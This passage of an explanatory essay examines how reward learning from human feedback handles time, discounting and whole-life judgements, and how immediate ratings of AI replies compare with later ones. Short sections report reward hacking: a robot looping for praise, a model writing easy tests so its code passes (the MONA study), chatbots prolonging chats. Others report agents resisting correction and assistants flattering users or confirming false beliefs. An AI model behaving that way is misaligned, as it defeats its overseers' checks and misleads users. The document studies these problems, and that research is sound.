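Without discounting, the system ranks the two lives equally. With the usual discounting, it ranks the declining life higher, because the good years come first. A discount factor above 1 reverses the order, but only by making later years count for more, which was Slote's explanation. Raising the first stage of the declining life from 8 to about 10.2 would then make up for the decline, but Velleman thinks some downturns are so bad for a life that no amount of earlier happiness could make up for them. No discount factor would give the two politicians different totals, because their lives have the same numbers in the same order.

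Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what someone's preferences must be like for a sum of rewards to represent them. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling and colleagues consider preferences between histories, which are complete sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Treating a life as a history, their five axioms are:

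- **Completeness.** Given any two lives, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** If they prefer A to B, they still prefer it when both options carry the same added chance of C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
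- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience before two possible futures can shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ, but cannot change it in any other way.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five exactly when they fit the rule

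$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is an experience, $h$ is everything that comes after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the experience, and $u$ is the value of a whole history. The discount factor may vary with the experience. The reward cannot depend on anything that happened earlier, a restriction computer scientists call the Markov property.

The fifth axiom is the one that conflicts with the politician's case. Suppose winning office and winning the lottery would be equally good with no struggle beforehand. If the same ten hard years come before each, the rule gives both lives the value $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$. Since $u(h)$ is the same for both, the two lives must still be equally good. Someone who thinks that office, but not the lottery, would redeem the hard years therefore violates the axiom, whatever the discount factor.

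Completeness and continuity are also less plausible for whole lives than for apples and bananas. A person choosing between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist may have no view about which life would be better, yet not be indifferent, because a slightly higher salary for nurses would not settle the choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function cannot represent goals that allow such incomparable options. Continuity fails if any chance of one kind of good, however small, outweighs a certainty of another. The chapter that defends adding up a life also holds that there are two orders of value, one "incommensurably superior" to the other, so even its additive view may not be expressible as a single number.

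Preferences and rewards can conflict even when no life story is involved. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can take a low, middle or high path, worth 100, 0 and 50 respectively, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that include jumps. None of these values looks irrational. But when he fits a model with a fixed discount factor to the high path and the four routes, it implies that the low path is worth −30 and the middle one −20, which is the wrong order, and no fixed factor avoids this.

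Pitis derives a discount factor from seven axioms. It can vary with the situation and the action, and can even exceed 1 for a while, as long as future rewards are discounted in the long run. But he assumes that a person's preferences about the future don't depend on their past. This makes sense for an agent on a cliff, but the previous ten years matter a lot to someone deciding whether to give a marriage one more.

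### Putting the past into the state

Engineers have a standard reply, which is to include the past in the state, the description of the situation that the system uses to work out a reward. Bowling and colleagues show that when the first four axioms hold, a suitable reward always exists. One defines the reward for an event as the amount by which it changes the value of the history so far:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

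Now $h$ is what came before. Suppose the politician's hard years are worth −10, and winning office or winning the lottery would each be worth 22 without them. If rewards don't depend on the past, a life with the hard years followed by either win totals 12. If the person instead values the life that ends in office at 20 and the one that ends with the lottery at 12, the new definition gives office a reward of 30 after the hard years and the lottery a reward of 22. The rewards add up to the person's value for each whole life because each reward depends on everything that came before it.

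Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a similar result even more simply. They include the full history in the state, set every reward to zero until the end, and give the system the value of the whole history as a single final reward. This works for any way of valuing histories, including Velleman's.

Reinforcement learning can therefore represent a life whose value is more than the sum of its moments. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, but that result assumes a fixed description of the state, and a richer description can remove the problem. For example, if a system must choose differently the second time from the first, a reward can express this task only if the state includes the first choice.

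This reply is limited, however, because both constructions begin with $u$, the value of the whole history, which the developer did not know. Carroll and colleagues say that their result does not help anyone choose $u$. Bowling and colleagues add that a limited agent may be unable to calculate a reward that depends on the entire past, since this may require a complete memory. A chatbot's record of a user contains what the user typed, so if the user never mentioned the ten hard years, no reward based on that record can take those years into account.

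### Asking people about whole lives

A developer who needs $u$ could try asking people for it. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, gave people short biographies of a fictional woman, Jen, who died suddenly and painlessly. Readers rated an extremely happy life as better than the same life with five additional years that were pleasant but less happy. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Readers also rated a terrible life as better when it included some additional, moderately bad years. Their ratings of the happy life were almost the same whether it lasted 30 years or 60.

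The readers cared about how a life ended as well as how much happiness it contained, which may support Velleman. But the extra years also lowered their ratings of Jen's total happiness, even though five slightly happy years cannot reduce a total. The readers were probably answering both questions from one overall impression, much as patients do when they follow the peak-end rule. If so, some of the preference for rising lives may come from the same habit.

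In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman says he expected the effect to vanish when the same people judged both versions one after the other, but it did not. When people had directly compared two sequences of discomfort, they had mostly avoided the one with discomfort added. They may really believe that disappointing last years make a whole life worse, or they may find a biography harder to add up than a list of pain ratings.

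Most data on how people judge their own lives come from surveys. The usual question is how satisfied they are with their "life as a whole these days", though "these days" restricts it to the present. A statement from Diener's Satisfaction With Life Scale comes closer to a judgement about a whole life: "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* examines theories that define well-being as satisfaction with one's life, and describes such measures as close to becoming a respectable guide to public spending.

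Critics have long suspected that people make up their answers on the spot. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the general question came first (correlation −0.12) and closely related when it came second (0.66). Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and found them more satisfied with their lives on the sunny ones. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, presumably because people then discounted their mood.

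Later research suggests that weather, mood and question order affect survey answers less than early experiments had indicated. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, examined answers from over a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather. Yap, Wortman and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, tested for effects of mood nine times and found little evidence of the large effects reported in the early experiments. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) pooled studies of question order and found that its effect was usually small. They argue that people rely mainly on things that are always on their minds, such as family, health and work, whatever the survey has just asked.

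Question order can still matter a great deal in some cases. Deaton (2012), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, found that asking people about politics before asking them to evaluate their lives lowered those evaluations by more than the worst of the crisis did.

Answers also vary over time. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for the women's feelings over a single day, reconstructed in a diary. If people simply recalled a judgement they had already made about their lives, their life satisfaction answers would probably be much steadier than their feelings on two different days. The life satisfaction correlation may be low partly because one survey question is a noisier measure than a whole diary.

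People thus partly construct their answers about their whole lives in the moment, but they seem to draw on much the same material each time. This makes the answers reliable enough for comparing large groups, where individual variation averages out. One person's answer on one afternoon is a much less reliable basis for a system to decide whether to encourage that person to resign.

### Judging a life from inside it

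Even someone whose answer never changed would give it at a particular age. Parfit (1982) considered whether a person could be timelessly concerned with their life as a whole. According to Carroll and colleagues, he thought this was impossible in practice, because people live in time and evaluate everything from some point within it.

An example from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how much the point of view can matter. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours yesterday, even though that would mean nine more hours of pain over their whole life. They would probably prefer the single hour if they were asked about a stranger's life, or about their own from a distance of forty years.

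In a later interview, Parfit (1995) said he was inclined to think the passage of time is a myth and that "now" is no more objective than "here". This would support caring equally about past and future experiences, but it would not enable anyone to do so. The patient would presumably still hope the operation was over.

Someone judging their own life also doesn't know how it will turn out. Velleman sees some wisdom in the ancient story of Solon, who refused to call the wealthy king Croesus happy without knowing how his life would end. On Velleman's account, a thirty-year-old who gives their life 8 out of 10 is rating the early part of it, and later events could still change what that part meant. At eighty, the same person would know nearly all of their life, but would look back with an old person's concerns. Either answer could be useful evidence, but each would reflect the age at which it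 was given.

### What a choice between two replies could convey

Suppose a contractor compares the two replies to the user who wants to leave a secure job, and picks the drier one because of a belief about what makes a life go well. Perhaps the user mentioned fifteen years of training, and the contractor thinks it would be a sad waste to give up just before the training brings results. If many contractors chose for such reasons, a reward model that read the whole prompt could learn to favour advice that helps past efforts succeed. The Bradley-Terry formula allows this, because the score can depend on the prompt and the reply in any way the network can learn.

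But the contractor knows only what the user wrote about their life in the prompt. The same reply might be good advice for someone with fifteen years of training and bad advice for someone who has stayed in the wrong career for fifteen years out of fear. The contractor also has to choose even if the two futures seem impossible to compare. Some interfaces allow a tie, but a tie would normally mean that the replies are equally good. And the contractor might have picked the drier reply simply because it was shorter.

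Comparisons of whole lives could convey more. A developer could show raters two life stories, as Diener and colleagues did with versions of Jen's life, and train a model to score each story as a whole. If 80% of raters preferred the rising life to the declining one, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the rising life 1.39 points ahead. A model could instead treat the well-being at each of the four stages as a reward and add up the rewards, as Christiano and colleagues did within a video clip. It would give both lives the same total and predict an even split.

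Such a model would still learn from people reading a few paragraphs about a stranger, and they might ignore how long each part of the life lasted. It also could not determine which of its stories matched the life of the user with the secure job.

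## What time span learning methods read into feedback

Any rule for learning from feedback implies a time span that each button press refers to, whether or not the developer intended one. Suppose a robot five steps from its goal takes one step closer, and someone watching presses a button worth +1.

### What one click could mean

The simplest reading is that the click is an immediate reward of 1 for that step alone, as if the robot had picked up a coin. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the robot to seek the largest return, so it plans ahead to collect more coins, and the discount factor sets how far ahead.

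But the person probably pressed the button because the step led towards the goal. In that case, the person was already judging the step and its expected consequences, and a robot that adds up future clicks would count those consequences more than once. It should instead take whichever step the person would rate highest. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe TAMER, their earlier method for doing this. It trains a model to predict the person's rating of each possible action, and the robot picks the action with the highest prediction. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0. Researchers call such a learner myopic, but it can still act far-sightedly if the person considers long-term consequences when rating actions.

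TAMER also needs an assumption about which moment a click refers to, since people take time to react. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that each click referred to what the robot had been doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.

A click could also be a comparison with the robot's usual behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the return the system can expect if it carries on from there as usual. $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The difference is the advantage of that action:

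$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In 2017, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that whether people praise or criticise a decision depends on how the learner already behaves, and they built a method called COACH on this finding. Suppose a robot that used to wander now walks reliably to the goal, and its trainer gradually stops giving feedback. In Knox and Stone's experiment, a step that got no response counted as a rating of zero, so the trainer's silence would lower the predicted rating of a good step. Under COACH, silence would mean that the step was about as good as usual and that nothing needed to change. Chatbot users may behave similarly. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to the first good answer and ignores the next ten is probably no less satisfied.

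### The positive circuits problem

Knox and Stone studied how far ahead a robot should plan when a person's clicks are its only rewards. Programmers who write their own reward formula rarely set the discount factor, γ, below 0.9. In five of six earlier projects that used live human feedback, researchers chose values from 0.7 to 0.9. The sixth used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

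Knox and Stone suspected that low values worked better because people praise more than they criticise. They checked the records of 46 people who had trained systems to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and 45 of them had given more positive than negative reward. Eight of the Tetris systems could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave mostly praise.

This much praise causes trouble when reaching the goal ends the task. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step back. A robot that keeps stepping forwards and backwards earns 0.5 every two steps indefinitely. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns more reward than it loses a positive circuit. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 25, while five straight steps to the goal earn just under 5, so the robot does best by never reaching the goal. At γ = 0.7, the loop is worth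 about 1.3 and the direct route about 2.8, so the robot goes to the goal.

They first tested this with 19 models of human reward from the hill-driving task and trained a system on each at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The systems collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, the trainers had given their feedback to a system with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one.

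In the next experiment, the robot therefore learned with its assigned discount factor while the trainer watched. Online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-square maze whose shortest route took 19 steps. Robots with higher discount factors reached the water less often. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished the robot. Trainers did seem to adapt, though. At γ = 0.99 and above, most punished more than they praised, and one trainer whose robot had γ = 0.9 complained that it hardly responded to the reward key.

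Knox and Stone then repeated the experiment with one change. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and continued, so reaching the water no longer ended its chance to receive praise. With 107 trainers, the success rate was now similar at every discount factor below 1.

The researchers blocked the usual path two squares before the goal and tested the robots that had mastered the route. Nine of the 19 with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of the 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. The myopic robots seem to have learned which steps to take, while some of the far-sighted ones had learned where the goal was.

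This advantage depended on thorough planning. In such a small maze, the robot could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between steps. In larger environments, systems have to plan mainly for situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone made the robot plan this way, it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, instead of 93. They recommended myopic learning for practical applications at the time, and far-sighted learning for research.

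The trainers may well have been thinking about the water all along. The problem was adding up feedback that already took the goal into account. Adding up thumbs-up ratings over a conversation carries a similar risk, because a chatbot could get a higher total by prolonging the conversation than by solving the user's problem.

### Partial return and regret

People who compare two clips may also be judging what happens in each clip or where it is heading. The total reward within a clip, which Christiano and colleagues used to predict raters' choices, is called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

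$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the return the robot could still get from a situation if it made no mistakes from then on.

Suppose the robot is again five steps from its goal, and every step gives a reward of −1. In clip A it takes three steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes three steps away. Both partial returns are −3, so a model based on partial return predicts that raters will split evenly. Regret also depends on the distance left at the end of each clip. The starting state has a value of −5. Clip A ends two steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0. Clip B ends eight steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.998, that a rater will choose A.

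Almost anyone would choose A, but partial return doesn't capture the reason because the clips stop before the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a similar case with two clips, one in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet.

Regret also separates good decisions from good luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return because the ticket brings in money. If the ticket was a bad bet, buying it has positive regret whether it wins or loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either partial return or regret, depending on their training and the question shown in the interface.

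#### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons contain enough information to recover the best behaviour. The proof relies on the fact that a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips that raters rank highest show what the robot should do in each situation.

They also prove that partial return offers no such guarantee, and give several cases where it fails. In one, the robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and of winning a prize. The gamble is a good bet only if the prize is worth more than 10. But raters who always choose the clip with the higher partial return prefer winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, so their preferences don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. If raters sometimes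 make mistakes, how often they do can reveal how large the differences in partial return are.

Mistakes don't help when episodes can vary in length. Adding 2 to every reward leaves the predicted choices between equally long clips unchanged. But in the example above, each step would then have a reward of 1 instead of -1, so the robot would do best by staying away from the goal.

The most important case for language models is a clip with only one step, such as the single replies that InstructGPT's raters compared. Such a clip has no later rewards to discount, so the partial return model predicts the same choices for every discount factor γ. Under this model, no number of these comparisons could show how much the raters cared about the future, so the developers have to choose γ themselves.

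#### What people chose

To compare the models with real choices, Knox and colleagues had online workers practise a delivery game on a grid and then compare pairs of short clips of it. In the game, a van lost a dollar or two for each move, could pick up coins, and earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination but lost 50 if it hit a sheep. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

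On a standard measure of error, where random guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better, the partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means that the partial return model typically gave the option a person had chosen a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Even the regret model left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, workers still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which suggests that they were considering what would happen after the clip ended.

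Both models produced vans that drove almost perfectly when there was plenty of data, and the regret model did so more often when data were limited. However, the researchers had added a second batch of clip pairs to help the partial return model, because with the first batch alone it had done worse than random driving.

The game may have favoured regret in another way. The workers knew how much everything was worth and where the destination was, so they could roughly estimate the loss from a wrong turn. A contractor comparing two replies about leaving a job lacks this kind of information. To judge regret, they would have to know the best possible advice and how the user's life would go after each reply.

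### Changing how raters judge

Developers could change how raters judge instead of changing the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using much the same delivery game. They aimed to influence how people expressed their goals without changing the goals themselves.

Their first experiment showed people either the partial return or the regret of each clip, without telling them to use it. Each group had about 40 people, and their choices clearly shifted towards matching the measure they saw. Showing people these numbers would not work in practice, because anyone who could calculate them would already know the reward function.

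Next, the researchers taught people to calculate either partial return or regret themselves, with ten people per group. In the same game, the training strongly shifted people's choices towards the matching model. In a new game with a spaceship, those who had learned partial return still used it, but those who had learned regret were no closer to the regret model than an untrained group. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating, probably because regret takes more effort to calculate. The untrained group was already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

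The easiest method was to change the question from the usual "Which path do you prefer?" One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, both questions moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the one about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people think about where the van ended up. Instead, it significantly moved them towards judging the quality of the decision.

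These results come from small groups playing simple games, but they suggest that the time span of a judgement depends partly on the question asked. A company that asks "Which reply do you prefer?" could instead ask which reply the user would be better off following. Raters might then think more about long-term effects, though they would have no more information about them.

Language models are still mostly trained on single replies, so asking raters a different question would change what they had in mind but not the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2024 result that developers can derive the main method for fine-tuning language models from either partial return or regret. Developers who assume partial return have to justify setting the discount factor γ to 0, as if only the present reply mattered. If they assume regret instead, they can use the same calculation and interpret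 the score as a judgement of the reply including its consequences. Two companies could therefore run the same code on the same ratings and disagree about whether their model had learned what pleases users now or what helps them later.

### Mistaken beliefs about what comes next

Looking beyond the end of a clip means predicting, and people can predict wrongly. Regret doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that raters know what the best behaviour is and where it leads. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that does. In their model, people add up the rewards in a clip and then add what they believe will follow it:

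$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Marklund and Van Roy call this the bootstrapped return. $V(s_T)$ is the rater's estimate of how well things will go after the clip ends, and it can be wrong. The learning system estimates $r$ and $V$ separately to distinguish what the rater wants from what the rater expects.

In the example with clips A and B, suppose the rater wrongly believes that the path loops round, so that one more step away from the goal would take the robot to it. To the rater, clip B then seems to end one step from the goal instead of eight.

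| Model of the rater | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | −5 | −11 | 99.8% |
| Bootstrapped return, belief in a loop | −5 | −4 | 27% |

Suppose this rater chooses B, as the last row predicts they usually will. A system that assumes regret, and whose model of the path correctly rules out a loop, has to explain the choice another way. It may infer that there is something valuable at the far end of the path, and go there. A system that assumes the bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken $V$ and still conclude that the rater wants to reach the goal quickly. Marklund and Van Roy give a similar example from chess. Raters may nearly always prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but the system should learn that they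 want to win, not that they like capturing queens.

They prove that this separation is possible under two conditions. First, some reward function must capture the person's preferences between possible futures, a condition that many whole-life judgements may violate. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. If both conditions hold, any $r$ and $V$ that together fit the person's choices between clips include the right $r$.

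The second condition also requires the person to believe that whatever happens in a clip affects the future only temporarily. This is reasonable for a robot that can always turn round, but a user who gives up a pension or moves to another country may expect the effects to be permanent.

Simulations on a five-by-five grid supported the theory. Marklund and Van Roy created two artificial raters with the same goal, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around, and their method recovered the same goal from both. Even on this small grid, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach reasonable accuracy, and many more when the raters' expectations influenced their choices more. Learning was faster when the two clips in each comparison ended in the same place, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out. Comparisons of career advice resemble the slowest cases, because two pieces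 of advice rarely lead to the same place and most of what matters about them lies in the future.

Mistaken beliefs affect the feedback real people give, according to a randomised trial with 211 participants in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026). The researchers first gave participants one understanding of how movement worked in a grid world, then changed it with written instructions. Participants' feedback changed with their understanding, whether they compared two clips, corrected a robot's path or decided when to switch it off, so the problem isn't specific to pairwise comparisons.

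Researchers had anticipated this problem and tried to correct for it. In simulations, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) showed that standard methods can infer the wrong goals from someone who misunderstands the controls. Its method first learned what the person believed the controls did, then used this to infer the goals correctly. For the user with the secure job, the equivalent would be to find out whether a rater chose the encouraging reply because they valued independence or because they thought new jobs were easy to find.

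### Far-sighted approval of single actions

If people already consider long-term consequences when they judge an action, a developer could design an agent to rely on this. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no goal of its own beyond the next action. Any long-term planning comes from the overseer, who approves of an action partly because of its likely long-term effects.

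This resembles TAMER, except that the rating is the considered judgement the overseer would give instead of a quick reaction. An experienced careers adviser might approve of asking the user about savings, even though encouragement is more pleasant to read, because the adviser can foresee what six months without pay would be like. The system could learn to ask about savings even with γ = 0.

Christiano argues for the proposal mainly on safety grounds. A machine that pursues a badly specified goal over a long period has a strong incentive to find clever ways of achieving it, and may resist correction. An approval-directed agent would let people correct it as long as its overseer would approve.

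*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) tests a related method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, and it earned a reward if the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because this made the program more likely to pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depended on how useful an overseer expected them to be, not on whether the program later passed. The model therefore had no incentive to write easy tests unless the overseer approved of them.

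The drawback is that the system can only look as far ahead as its overseer. A system trained on the results of chess games could learn a grandmaster's queen sacrifice, but one trained on an amateur's approval would never learn it, because the amateur would probably reject the move. Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help the overseer evaluate actions. Reliable assistants would extend the overseer's foresight, but an AI system that influenced the overseer's expectations could also distort it. MONA also doesn't prevent a system from fooling the overseer within a single step.

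Approval therefore works best where someone can tell good steps from bad ones before the outcome is known. A careers adviser can recognise that a user who leaves a job with no savings is taking a big risk. The adviser will find it much harder to foresee whether this particular user will be glad at sixty to have left, and asking for approval of one reply at a time doesn't make that easier.

### Learning from present-biased people

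Foresight isn't enough if people give too little weight to the future they foresee. With an ordinary discount factor, each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. A great deal of behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward after a delay of $t$ getting the weight

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

A larger $k$ means a more impatient person. At $k = 1$ per day, a reward tomorrow is worth half as much as one today, but a reward in 31 days is worth only about 3% less than one in 30. Someone who discounts like this may be unwilling to wait from today until tomorrow for a larger reward, but willing to wait the extra day when both rewards are a month away.

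Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With $k = 1$ and each event one step after the last, the whole plan looks worthwhile beforehand:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

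Once the person has bought the membership and is about to exercise, the remaining plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Their preference has reversed even though they have learned nothing new. Skalse and Abate note that only exponential discounting, which uses a fixed γ, never produces such reversals.

A system that assumes a fixed γ would misread this person. If it treats both buying a membership and going straight home as deliberate choices, it has to infer that they enjoy buying memberships. It could avoid this conclusion by treating one of the choices as a random slip, but it would then have to decide which one.

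Telling the system that people discount hyperbolically does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that even perfect knowledge of how such a person behaves is not, in general, enough to work out what would be best by the person's own rewards. Part of the difficulty is that people can respond to their own impatience in different ways. They might stick to the original plan, abandon it each time the moment comes, or foresee that they will abandon it and never buy the membership.

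A single decision can also fit very different rewards. Suppose another person is putting off a small chore with an immediate reward of −1.5 and a later reward of 1. At the moment of decision, the chore is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1, the same as the exercise. A system that observed only these two decisions would predict that both people give up equally often. But if the future counted in full, the exercise would be worth 14 and the chore −0.5, so only the person who skips the exercise is making a mistake they have reason to regret.

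Still, some errors about a person matter more than others. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who were short-sighted or misunderstood their environment, while the learning system assumed they had neither flaw. It found that the error in the inferred rewards closely followed how badly the assumed model predicted the person's behaviour, and was small when the predictions were nearly right. An occasional lapse in willpower may therefore do little harm, but a system that learns mainly from moments of temptation could go badly wrong.

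A more realistic model of a person doesn't always lead to better help, either. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated an app that decides when to remind people who discount hyperbolically of a distant goal, such as recovering through physiotherapy. They found that, under some simplifying assumptions, modelling these people with a particular fixed discount factor guarantees that the app never misses a necessary reminder, though it sends some unnecessary ones. When the app also had to learn how its environment worked, it did better with this simpler model than with the correct hyperbolic one. But the researchers had set recovery as the goal in advance, so the app didn't have to infer what the person really wanted.

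A chatbot developer usually has to infer it from much less evidence. Suppose the user with the secure job gives a thumbs-up on Sunday evening to a plan to resign the next day, then asks on Monday morning for help putting it off. Present bias would explain the change, but so would a talk with their partner over breakfast, and the record of clicks would be the same in both cases.

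## How immediate ratings of AI compare with later outcomes

The most direct way to find out whether people stand by their ratings is to ask them to rate the same reply again later. Most studies of how people use AI instead compare ratings with other measures, such as signs of regret, willingness to apologise, or well-being a few weeks later. A reply can do badly on those measures even if the person would give it the same rating again.

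### Asking the same person twice

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. When someone talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel, homework or careers, BITE immediately asked them to rate the conversation. If they later opened an email that seemed related, BITE showed them the old conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently. Of the 182 conversations it captured, 71 received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart.

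| What people rated (1 to 5) | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

On average, people rated the replies less favourably the second time on every dimension. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly. Five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05 by luck alone. A common correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01, which the result for trust does not meet.

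The result also rests on very few people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would almost never happen by chance if the ratings were independent of each other, yet the p-value is .068. The researchers therefore probably compared people instead of single ratings, which is the right approach when each person supplies many ratings. The test's usual approximation gives a p-value of .068 when the ratings of four people all change in the same direction.

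It is also unclear what happened between the two ratings. BITE treated an email as related if it was on the same topic and more than half of the distinct words across the two texts appeared in both. Such an email might confirm a hotel booking, but it does not show that the person took the assistant's advice or that the advice worked. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, while careers and relationships were rare. Two days later, a student may well have checked the answer to an assignment, but someone who asked about leaving a job would still know little about how the decision will turn out.

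Nobody re-rated conversations after the same delay without a related email, so the study cannot show whether later events caused the changes. If the first ratings were near the top of the scale, they had more room to fall than to rise. Taking part may also have made people stricter. One participant said the repeated questions made her notice how often the assistant agreed with her.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. An estate agent emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, fully confident in ChatGPT's description of it, until one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. By contrast, a teaching assistant who had discussed a project with an AI assistant raised his ratings of the conversation's relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

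### Thumbs and signs of regret

Company records cover far more people than BITE did, though they seldom contain a second rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site of the AI company Anthropic. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

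A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the team mainly measured the potential for it. This potential exists when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them, declares their partner toxic, or writes all of the user's messages to someone they are dating. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

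Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

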